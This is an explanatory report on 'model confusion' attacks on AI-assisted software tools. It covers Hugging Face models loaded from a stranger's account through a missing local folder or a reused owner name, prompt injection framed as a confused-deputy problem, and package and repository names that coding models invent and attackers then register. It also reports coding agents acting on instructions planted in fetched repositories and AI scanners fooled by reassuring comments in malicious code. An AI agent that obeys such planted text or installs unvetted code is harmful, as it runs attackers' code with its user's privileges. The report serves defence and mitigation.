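# Model confusion attacks on AI-assisted software tools

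## What model confusion means and how AI software tools act on model output

Model confusion is a loose name for attacks on software that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) models. The attacker gets the software to misinterpret something and act on the mistake. The software may follow a name to the attacker's file, treat a stranger's text as an order from the user, or treat a harmful script as safe.

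These misreadings matter more as the tools do more, because a misreading that once produced a bad suggestion can now cause a malicious program to run. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code on a developer's behalf. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, point out that such agents also install dependencies (outside components that a program uses) and call external services, typically on a machine where the developer has wide privileges. Other tools use a model to judge whether code is malicious.

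### A term with two senses

Security researchers have not settled on what "model confusion" covers. The security company Checkmarx uses the term for one attack on model repositories, the public sites from which developers download AI models. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes how, when a program tries to load a model from a missing local folder, the loading software fetches a stranger's model from the repository Hugging Face. The name echoes dependency confusion, an older attack in which an installer downloads a public package that has the same name as a company's internal one. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the name Model Namespace Reuse for a similar attack. The attacker registers an abandoned owner name, and programs that fetch a model by that name receive the attacker's version.

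No model misreads anything in these attacks. Ordinary software looks up a name, and the model is the object that arrives by mistake.

In the looser sense, the model itself does the misreading, and the terms are even less settled. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses "role confusion" for cases where untrusted text imitates a trusted source and gains its authority. A passage in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) lists "prompt confusion" among the possible effects of text that spyware authors aim at AI scanners. From here on, this report uses "model confusion" for any attack that works because a model, or the program around it, misreads a name, a speaker or a piece of code. This is a deliberately broad working definition, not an established one.

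### From a request to an action

Following one request from start to finish helps show where a misreading can do damage. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the developer's own machine. In its example, the user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

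The model receives more than the user's request. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, sends a list containing definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a description of which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the request itself. OpenAI's server adds its own system message. Each message has a role, a label that determines how much weight its content should have. The order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant, where "assistant" means the model's own earlier messages. The server then converts the whole list into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens in response.

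That output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model calls a function named "shell" with a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message and the turn ends.

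The old prompt stays in place as an exact prefix of the new one, so the README now follows the user's request in the same sequence. Whoever wrote the README has contributed to the model's input. In the description of Ye and colleagues, the model receives everything as "a single continuous stream of tokens", with role tags to mark off the parts. (Their experiments, which a later section takes up, suggest that models often go by the style of a passage and not by its tag.)

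Some coding assistants mix sources before any tool call takes place. According to *XOXO* (2025), a study of attacks on these assistants, they automatically add related project files to the prompt without separating trustworthy sources from others. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, put the same point formally. They let D stand for the text that the developer wrote and U for text from untrusted sources, and they treat the model as sampling its output from

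π( · | D ∪ U),

a probability distribution that depends on the union of the two. A union keeps the contents of both sets and drops the record of which set each item came from. Unless some outside mechanism restores that record, an instruction in U has the same standing as one in D.

The same prompt can yield one tool call on one run and a different call, or none, on the next. That uncertainty ends when the harness executes a call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this the tool invocation moment and argue that the decision to permit an action belongs there. Even if a model emits a command to delete files in only one run out of a hundred, the files are deleted in that run if the harness executes the command.

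They argue that, for the same reason, a written instruction to the model cannot count as enforcement. The model only proposes an action, and a separate component must be able to refuse it. In Codex, that component is the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits file and network access, but Bolin notes that it covers only the built-in shell tool. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants find and call outside tools, and those tools must enforce their own limits.

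People and other software besides a harness can also turn model output into action. A developer might paste a suggested install command into a terminal, or an automated build system might admit a file because an AI scanner returned the word "safe".

### Three ambiguities

The cases in the following sections fall roughly into three groups, according to what the tool gets wrong. The groups are meant to organise this report and don't come from a standard taxonomy.

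One ambiguity concerns what a name refers to:

A model recommends a software package by a made-up name that an attacker has already registered, so the install command fetches the attacker's code.

Another concerns who is speaking:

A coding agent opens a bug report in which a stranger has written an instruction to run a command. The agent runs the command as though its user had asked for it.

The last concerns whether code is harmful:

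> A script that steals passwords begins with a comment that describes it as a routine test.
> An AI scanner labels the script safe, and the build system lets it through.

A real attack can fit more than one of these categories. Schneier on Security discusses spyware whose opening text has no effect when the file runs. The text is apparently meant to disrupt an AI scanner, for instance by making the model refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious part. The scanner is supposed to decide whether code is harmful, but it fails because text in the file influences the scan. The same passage adds that conventional methods, such as matching known patterns or observing what the code does, still work.

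I would not read much into the grouping beyond its one practical use, which is that the remedies differ.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Mistakes about who is speaking are the most studied kind of model confusion, mostly under the name prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. Ye and colleagues define it as an attack in which low-privilege content gains the authority of a higher-privilege role. A simple example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A recruiter's software asks a model to score each CV against a list of requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model follows it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only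 writes something that it later processes.

The title of the NCSC article refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types a fragment of the database language SQL into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by using parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the visitor's entry as an instruction. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no equivalent place to separate instructions from data. A database engine handles the two differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Training can make the model favour some of those tokens, but the underlying mechanism still does not distinguish instructions from data.

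He proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy. The phrase comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story Hardy calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators let it write to that directory. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output wiped out the billing records.

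The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to express which one it was using for a given file. His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user would not have one.

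Later writers disagree about how broadly the term applies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the authenticated user lacks permission for a resource but the agent has it, as when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. Under that definition, a stranger's bug report that hijacks an agent would not qualify, because the stranger is not the user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, including the NCSC, uses the term more broadly. Its example is an intruder who compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The broader definition suits coding agents better, because the people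 who plant text for them to read are usually outsiders.

The NCSC article's central claim is that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, limit what those injections can do, and drop any use whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection.

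I think the contrast with Hardy is a little less sharp than it looks. Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Both that call and the capabilities Hardy preferred control which authority a compiler uses on whose behalf, without making it any better at judging requests. Developers can put the same kind of control around a model that remains easy to fool. The article's design advice takes this approach, citing a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party drops to that party's privileges. The obstacle is practical, and Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in their review of 89 sources that applied the capability discipline from end to end. More recently, the NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tight control of access.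 Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that formal guidance was still in preparation.

### Bugs and poisoned models

Confusion can arise even when every component works as intended, unlike an ordinary software bug, which is a mistake in code that a corrected version removes. A coding agent, for example, is supposed to open the README and use what it finds there. Hardy noticed something similar at Tymshare, where the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators gave the compiler its licence. Attacks on names are more like ordinary bugs, since a developer can often remove the ambiguity by writing the name more precisely.

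In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the data that a developer uses to train or adjust a model, and the damage remains in the model's parameters in every later use. Munir and colleagues separate this from the attack they study, which acts only through the model's input during use and requires no access to the model or its training data. Replacing the model with a clean copy fixes poisoning but not confusion, because the clean copy is just as easily confused. Both can still occur in one incident, because a misread name may lead software to load a poisoned model.

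### How researchers measure these attacks

Studies of these attacks mostly use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that a scanner labels malicious. A false positive is a harmless sample that the scanner labels malicious.

Suppose a scanner examines 100 malicious files and 900 harmless ones. It flags 80 of the malicious files, a detection rate of 80%, and 45 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Those 45 false positives make up more than a third of the scanner's 125 alarms. An attacker then adds a reassuring comment to each malicious file, and the scanner flags only 60 of them. If success means getting past the scanner, the attack success rate is 40%. But 20 malicious files had already got past without a comment, so the comment accounts for only 20 of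 those 40 percentage points.

A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Munir and colleagues tested ten code-writing models on tasks that included a comment with an insecure request. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the results, depending on the model, contained a weakness of at least medium severity. On ordinary tasks without such comments, which serve as a baseline, the range was 1.7% to 5.1%. The two sets used different tasks, so the gap is not an exact measure of the comments' effect, but the difference in tasks seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

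The stated goal matters as much. In one of their tests, Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent had uploaded a file of secrets to a remote server. Munir and colleagues counted vulnerable code as soon as the model wrote it, whether or not any developer would have accepted it. The same success rate would therefore mean completed thefts in the first study but only suggested code in the second.

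## Local model paths that load a stranger's model from Hugging Face

The attack that Checkmarx calls Model Confusion exploits how the loader, the function that looks up a model's name, handles a missing folder. A better model would not prevent the attack, because the mistake is not in any model's output. The next section covers cases where coding models do make the mistake, by inventing package names.

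### Dependency confusion

The attack adapts an older one against software packages. Installers such as npm (for JavaScript) and pip (for Python) fetch packages by name from public registries, but many companies also keep internal packages in a private registry. SLSA (2024), a security framework for software supply chains, describes a common setup in which a build looks in the private registry first, then in the public one if the package isn't there. This setup is fragile because every machine must be configured correctly. A machine that never checks the private registry will look for the internal name in the public one and install whatever package an outsider has published under it.

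The researcher Alex Birsan showed in 2021 how well this works. He published packages under the names of companies' internal packages and got his code to run inside their networks. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that 35 companies were affected, including Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Tesla, and that he earned $130,000 in bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). He could find the names in public scripts because build processes often copied lists of internal packages into them, as he explains in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Dependency Confusion Can Allow Malicious Packages to Insert Themselves Into Builds*.

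Installers sometimes fetched the public package even when the private one was also available. As Willison noted in *Dependency Confusion* (2021), one pip option makes it check both registries and install the highest version number, which an attacker can set as high as they like. The model loader instead looks locally first and tries the public source only if that fails, without comparing versions, much like the setup SLSA describes.

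### One argument for two kinds of name

Programs that use Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, load a model with the function `from_pretrained()`. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the function can load weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from a local directory or from the Hub, the company's public repository. The directory path or Hub name goes in the same argument, which *Auto Classes*, also from Hugging Face, lists as `pretrained_model_name_or_path`. A Hub name is an owner and a model separated by a slash, such as `google/gemma-7b`. A relative path to a folder inside another folder has the same form.

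Suppose a developer trains a model and saves it as `some-model` in a folder called `checkpoints`. Their script loads it from `checkpoints/some-model`. On the developer's machine that path exists, so the loader reads the model from disk and the script works.

The developer later shares the script without the folder, and a colleague runs it. The loader finds no local folder, so it treats the same string as the Hub name for the user `checkpoints`'s model `some-model`. If the Hub has no such model, the colleague gets an error. But if an attacker has registered the username `checkpoints` and uploaded a model called `some-model`, the loader downloads it and the script continues.

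Checkmarx demonstrated this with an official code sample from an unnamed Fortune 500 company. The sample looked for a model in `checkpoints`, but the company's repository did not include one. Running the sample without the local model opened the calculator program, a harmless action commonly used to prove that an outsider's code has run. The calculator did not open when the local model was present. The company fixed the sample within a day of Checkmarx's report.

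### When the attack works

Checkmarx gives five conditions:

1. The model is missing from the victim's machine, or is in a different folder.
2. The path does not start with `./` or `/`, either of which forces a local lookup, and contains no characters that Hugging Face bars from usernames.
3. The path has exactly two parts.
4. The code does not set the option `local_files_only` to true.
5. The attacker owns the Hub username that matches the first part of the path.

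Whether the code is vulnerable can therefore depend on small differences in how a developer writes the path. `./checkpoints/some-model` is safe, and so is a path with a third folder in front, because a Hub name cannot have three parts. An underscore in the first folder's name also currently protects the path, because usernames cannot contain underscores, but Checkmarx warns against relying on this rule because Hugging Face might change it.

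Shared code meets the first condition when it leaves out its model files. A developer who writes the shortest version of the call will often meet the second, third and fourth without thinking about them. The attacker only has to meet the fifth, by registering a username. Birsan worked from leaked names, but Checkmarx says model confusion is effective because people tend to keep models in folders with predictable names.

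### Code execution or a substituted model

What happens after the download depends mainly on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Some models need Python code that Transformers does not include. When the setting is on, the loader runs code from the model's repository on the user's machine. An attacker who owns that repository gets remote code execution, with access to any files and credentials the user's program can reach.

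Hugging Face tells developers to turn the setting on only for repositories they trust, after reading the code. A developer who turns it on for a model in their own folder may think they have followed that advice, but the setting also applies if the loader finds a stranger's model instead.

When the setting is off, which is the default, the loader should refuse the repository's code but still load its weights. The program then runs a substituted model. An attacker could, for example, replace a spam filter with one that lets their own messages through. The user might not notice, because the program still runs and most of its answers look right.

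Pluto Security describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, in which one field of a model's configuration file made Transformers run an attacker's code even with `trust_remote_code` off. It affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines that also had the optional kernels package. Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025, and the corrected version, 5.3.0, on 4 March 2026. During those six months, a missing model folder could lead to code execution, not just a substituted model, on some machines that did not meet Checkmarx's conditions for code execution.

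TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* puts downloads of the vulnerable versions at about 232 million. The number of exposed machines was probably far smaller, since automated builds download the same library repeatedly and Transformers does not enable kernels by default. Then, in July 2026, Zaban and Shani's *FaceHugger* reported flaws that bypassed the same setting in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library. Leaving the setting off is still sensible, but it does not make a stranger's model safe to load.

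### What Checkmarx found and reported

Besides `checkpoints`, Checkmarx found the folder name `outputs` in code from a Fortune 100 company, and `models-tmp`, `results` and `ckpts` elsewhere. The username `checkpoints` was still free, so Checkmarx registered it to keep attackers from doing so. It says it registered other names for the same reason but does not list them. Hugging Face briefly locked Checkmarx out for violating its terms of service, then restored the account.

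Other people already owned several risky names, including `namespace`, which Hugging Face's `huggingface_hub` library uses, and `pretrained`, which appears in Amphion, an open-source toolkit for generating audio. `output`, `result`, `tmp` and `checkpoint` were also taken. Checkmarx had found no malicious activity and could not tell why the owners had chosen these names. Some may just have wanted a short username.

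Checkmarx reported the problem to Hugging Face on 22 October 2025 and to Amphion on 8 December 2025. Hugging Face's security team suggested additional mitigations. The company's guide still describes the same function as loading models from either the Hub or a local directory, so this appears to be intended behaviour.

Checkmarx's demonstration is good evidence that the attack works against code a large company had published, but it is unclear how common vulnerable code is. Checkmarx, which sells security products, does not say how many projects are vulnerable and keeps its methods for finding sensitive names private.

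Checkmarx also presents the attack as new, but the term "model confusion" is at least two years older. A post by 5stars217 (2023) lists it among several ways to compromise a company through its machine learning systems, and describes it as somewhat like Birsan's dependency confusion, but for models. The post accompanied a talk at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference, and AI Village's *DEFCON 31* schedule lists Adrian Wood as the speaker. Wood's description is a loose analogy. Checkmarx added the specific route through a missing local folder and the conditions under which it works.

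### When a model's owner changes

In Model Namespace Reuse, the developer correctly writes the name of the public model they mean to load, but the account name in it now belongs to someone else. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), the original Unit 42 report, traces this to Hugging Face making the names of deleted accounts available to anyone.

Their invented example is a dental model called `DentalAI/toothfAIry`. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that load the model fail, which gives their developers a reason to investigate. If an attacker then registers DentalAI and uploads a replacement, the programs load it and the failures stop.

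A transfer of ownership is harder to notice. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, acquires DentalAI and takes over its models. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. DentalAI then deletes its unused account. If an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model called `toothfAIry`, that model takes priority over the redirect, and the programs start loading it without any interruption.

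Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that can deploy models directly from Hugging Face. They looked for models that Google still listed as verified even though the owner's account was gone. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment it ran in, a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment.

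The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers gained the permissions of the endpoint that hosted the model. They removed the hostile code from both models after the tests.

They also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose owner names anyone could register. These projects were exposed to attack, but the count is not evidence that anyone had attacked them. It is still a firmer indication of scale than anything available for the missing-folder attack.

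Garrett Calpouzos of the security company Sonatype told Hackread that the attack is "essentially repo-jacking by another name", meaning the takeover of an abandoned repository's name (*Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*). He said some package platforms already use placeholder packages to stop attackers from taking such names. The comparison suggests that Hugging Face could stop much of the problem itself by never letting anyone reuse a deleted owner's name.

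### Which fixes remove the ambiguity

The two attacks call for different fixes, because in one the developer wanted a local folder and in the other a public model.

| Fix | Developer wanted a local folder | Developer wanted a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit local path | Removes the ambiguity | Helps only after the developer has saved a checked copy |
| Offline mode or `local_files_only` | Stops the download, but leaves the name ambiguous | Stops new downloads, including genuine updates |
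| Allowlist of model names | Blocks names that are not on the list | Misses a new owner behind an approved name |
| Pinned commit | Does not fit, as the local model has no Hub commit | Ties the name to fixed contents |

For a local model, the best fix is to write a path that can only refer to a folder, such as an absolute path or a relative path that begins with `./` or `../`. If the folder is missing, the loader can only report an error.

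Offline mode, set with the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, prevents downloads for every call, and `local_files_only` prevents them for a single call. With either setting, a name can still refer to a Hub model. Hugging Face's installation instructions show offline mode with the Hub name `google-t5/t5-small`, and the library loads that model from its cache of earlier downloads. If a machine has already downloaded a stranger's model, the same name could therefore load it again offline. Someone who turns on offline mode after a suspected attack should also clear the cache.

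According to Checkmarx, Hugging Face's security team recommends that large organisations pay for its Enterprise Hub and set up an allowlist of approved models. This limits which wrong models can be loaded. However, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes an optional content access policy that blocks chosen parts of the Hub for people who connect from the organisation's own network addresses, so it might not cover a developer who runs the same script from home.

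Pinning is the strongest of these fixes for a public model. The developer adds a `revision` argument that identifies one commit, a saved state of the repository. Git, the version-control system behind the Hub, computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so an attacker who recreates the repository cannot put different files behind the old identifier. The argument also accepts tag and branch names, including the default branch `main`, but these don't give the same protection because the repository's owner can point them at new files. Pinning doesn't show that the original commit was safe, so someone has to check it first.

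For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning a model, copying it to storage the organisation controls and loading it from there. If the code uses an explicit path to the copy, a missing folder or a change of owner cannot redirect the loader. They also advise searching code for model names in less obvious places, such as default arguments and comments.

Most of these fixes depend on the person who wrote the code, but the attack usually harms someone else who runs it. The user can set the offline variable without editing the code, but only if every model the project needs from the Hub is already on the machine.

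## Package and repository names that coding models invent

In the missing-folder attack, the developer typed the ambiguous name, but when a coding model writes a program, the model chooses the packages the program needs, and some of them don't exist. Researchers call a reference to a nonexistent package a package hallucination. While nobody owns the name, the installer just reports an error, which does little harm. If an attacker registers the name before the install command runs, the command installs the attacker's code.

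That attack is called slopsquatting, from "slop", a word for careless AI output. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

The attacker needs no special access to the model and no access to the victim's machine. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes an attacker who asks models programming questions, collects the nonexistent package names in their answers, and publishes a malicious package under each name. A developer who later asks a similar question may be given one of those names and install the package. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, or on npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in model fees.

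### Why the names look right and come back

A model produces a package name token by token, as it produces everything else. Unless it looks the name up, it has no list of real packages to check against, and a name that follows the usual conventions is as easy to write as a real one. In one response that Churilov prints, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/auto` and then `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the second exists. (Outsiders can't register the first, because the part before the slash is a scope, a prefix that one owner controls.)

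Models can also get Python package names wrong because a package's name in code can differ from its name in the registry. For example, a developer installs the image library `Pillow` but writes `import PIL` to use it. Churilov suggests that tutorials and posts often use the informal name, and that different models learn the same mistake because AI companies train them on much the same public text. He also suggests that models extend naming patterns too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service` that come only inside its main package, but models treat them as separate packages. Both explanations are plausible, but he did not test either.

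An invented name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested whether such names recur in *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security, 2025). They put 500 Python requests to four models and repeated each request ten times. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Paket-Halluzination*, 58% of the invented names appeared more than once, and 43% appeared in all ten repeats. An attacker can therefore find names that recur by repeating the same requests.

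### Rates from 2024 to 2026

The same USENIX study is the usual baseline for how often models invent names. It covered 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they referenced, and open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. About half the questions came from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. They were split evenly between Python and JavaScript. He collected 199,840 responses and extracted the package names from install commands and import statements. The table shows the share of these mentions that were invented and the share of responses with at least one invented name.

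| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented name | Refusals and responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst on one measure and best on the other. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and a response without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov set it to minimal reasoning to save money, which may also have affected its answers.

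Only the share of mentions is comparable with the 2024 figures. All five models fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, so none did better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the older models. The clearest change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model whose weights are public, now performs like the commercial models, although a result from one large model is weak evidence about the small ones that people run on their own computers.

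The test questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look too low. None of the models could search the web or a registry, which could also have affected the rates. The models invented names roughly twice as often for questions written by a language model as for questions from Stack Overflow. All five models invented names more often for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

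### How live registry checks lowered the rates

These figures come from version 4 of Churilov's paper, published in November 2026, which replaced all earlier versions. The earlier versions compared each name with package lists saved before the models responded, so they counted packages published in between as invented. They also counted correct import lines as errors when a package's import name differed from its registry name, as with `PIL` and Pillow.

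For version 4, Churilov queried PyPI and npm directly, using two methods for each registry. He counted a name as absent only if both methods found nothing in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Because a package could have appeared between April, when the models answered, and November, when he checked, he also compared each package's creation date with the time of the response. If the package was created after the response, the model had invented the name before someone registered it.

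For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model answered, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The rates for all five models fell by about a fifth.

The 2024 figures have not had the same corrections and may include some of the same false alarms. The apparent lack of progress since then is therefore less certain than the similar rates of 3.59% and 3.63% suggest.

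### The names that all five models share

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. (The earlier count was 127, but 26 of those were correct import statements.) The 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, but by Churilov's counts they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of models from four companies.

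The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 npm names on the list, but not the other four, which are in Ember's scope. PyPI's security team reviewed only the earlier, longer list, so it is unclear how many of the current 88 Python names outsiders could register.

Churilov accidentally published the list in a public repository on 30 April 2026, and it stayed there until 7 November. He used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. While the list was public, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each case. In the main comparison, which matched published names with similar unpublished ones, the counts were 0 of 87 and 2 of 101. With groups this small, he could have reliably detected only a rise from about 1% to at least 10.5%, so a smaller effect is still possible.

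A registration is not necessarily an attack. Of the 24 unpublished names, one had carried malware that npm removed, and another was an openly declared reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22 packages. The one published name that someone registered led to an empty package.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test. The registries had since removed the malware. The 13 npm names now hold placeholders, and the ten PyPI names no longer have packages. This shows that models still suggest names after the registry has removed the malware, but not that a model's suggestion ever led anyone to install it.

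### Repositories and agent skills

Coding agents also fetch projects from GitHub, where a project's full name consists of an owner and a repository name. Users tend to remember only the repository name. Someone who wants librepods, a tool for using AirPods with non-Apple devices, may type "clone librepods" and leave the agent to supply the owner, `kavishdevar`.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack on such guesses adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting. The attacker picks a project that is becoming popular, finds out which wrong owner the models tend to supply, and registers that name if it is free. The attacker's repository contains instructions addressed to the agent. An agent that fetches the repository and reads them may run a command, so a mistake about a name leads to a prompt injection. An attacker could build a botnet, a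 network of hijacked computers, this way, but the researchers did not build one.

They first tested six models without search tools, asking each for the command to clone a named repository. For ten repositories created in 2025, the models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of runs on average. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and repository, the model never got the owner right. For five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, the average error rate was 0.9%. The paper's abstract gives a rate of "up to 85%" for cloning, but the detailed results reach 100% for both cloning and installing skills.

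These rates are far above the 3.6–5.0% for packages, mostly because the repositories were new. Many appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned who owned them. The rate for old repositories is lower than any of the package rates, which supports this explanation.

The task was also harder, because a model can often answer a programming question with well-known packages, but to clone a particular project it must name the one correct owner. A third difference is that the 85% and 100% figures are maxima for particular cases, whereas the package rates are averages over about 40,000 questions per model. That explains little of the gap for repositories, where the average is also above 90%.

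In 27% of runs on the recent repositories, the model named a nonexistent owner whose name anyone could have registered. Most wrong answers named an owner that an attacker could not register, usually an existing account or a filler such as "username". All six models sometimes repeated the project's name as the owner, which makes that error easy to predict.

Agents can also get the name wrong when installing a skill, which is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the assistant OpenClaw, gives each skill a display name and a separate identifier. When the researchers asked OpenClaw to install "skill vetter", whose identifier is `skill-vetter`, it dropped the word "skill" in 38 of 40 trials and requested an identifier that nobody had registered. They attribute this to ClawHub's installation guide, which repeats the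 word so often that the model seems to treat it as filler.

OpenClaw chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 trials across 14 skills, including every trial for ten of the skills. Spira and colleagues had picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause these errors, so the results show that an attacker can find vulnerable skills, but they don't show that 90% of all installations from ClawHub go wrong.

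The researchers then tested the whole attack on six coding assistants. They registered the wrong owner name that models most often gave for librepods and put a harmless copy of the project there. To keep outsiders safe, they added the hostile instructions only to copies on their own machine. They ran 20 trials of each setup, and the attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of them. Windsurf fetched the wrong repository every time and acted on the instructions in 13 trials. Cursor fetched it in only 7 trials, and in one setup acted on the instructions in 4 of those.

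GitHub told the researchers that this was not a flaw in its platform, because users are supposed to be able to create repositories under any available name.

### Evidence of real installations

Researchers have also published harmless packages under unclaimed names to see who would install them. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early test by Bar Lanyado, who put 2,500 programming questions to several models. One name the models repeatedly invented was `huggingface-cli`, where the correct package was `huggingface[cli]`. Lanyado published a package under the invented name in early 2024 and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. The count doesn't distinguish people who followed a model's suggestion from people who guessed the name themselves or automated systems that copy new packages.

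A name that a model invents once can spread if people copy the model's output. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces one such name, `react-codeshift`, to a set of 47 skills that a language model wrote and a developer uploaded to GitHub in October 2025. The name blends those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The skills contained instructions for agents to run it with `npx`, which downloads and runs an npm package. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. Nearly all were copies of the original, and one was a Japanese translation.

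Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, saw about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to registry mirrors and security scanners. Downloads of an unused package normally then drop to zero, but this one kept getting one to four a day. He concludes from this that agents were following the skills, which seems likely, though download counts don't identify who or what made the requests. His package was empty, and he reports no harm.

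The best evidence of agents installing such packages comes from a test made public in August 2026. It concerned `llms.txt`, a file that describes a website and its software to AI agents. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted the researchers' server when run.

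A machine at a Fortune 500 company made contact within an hour, and a few dozen other responses followed. The packages also reported which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. This is much stronger evidence than a download count because it shows that the code ran and that agents were involved.

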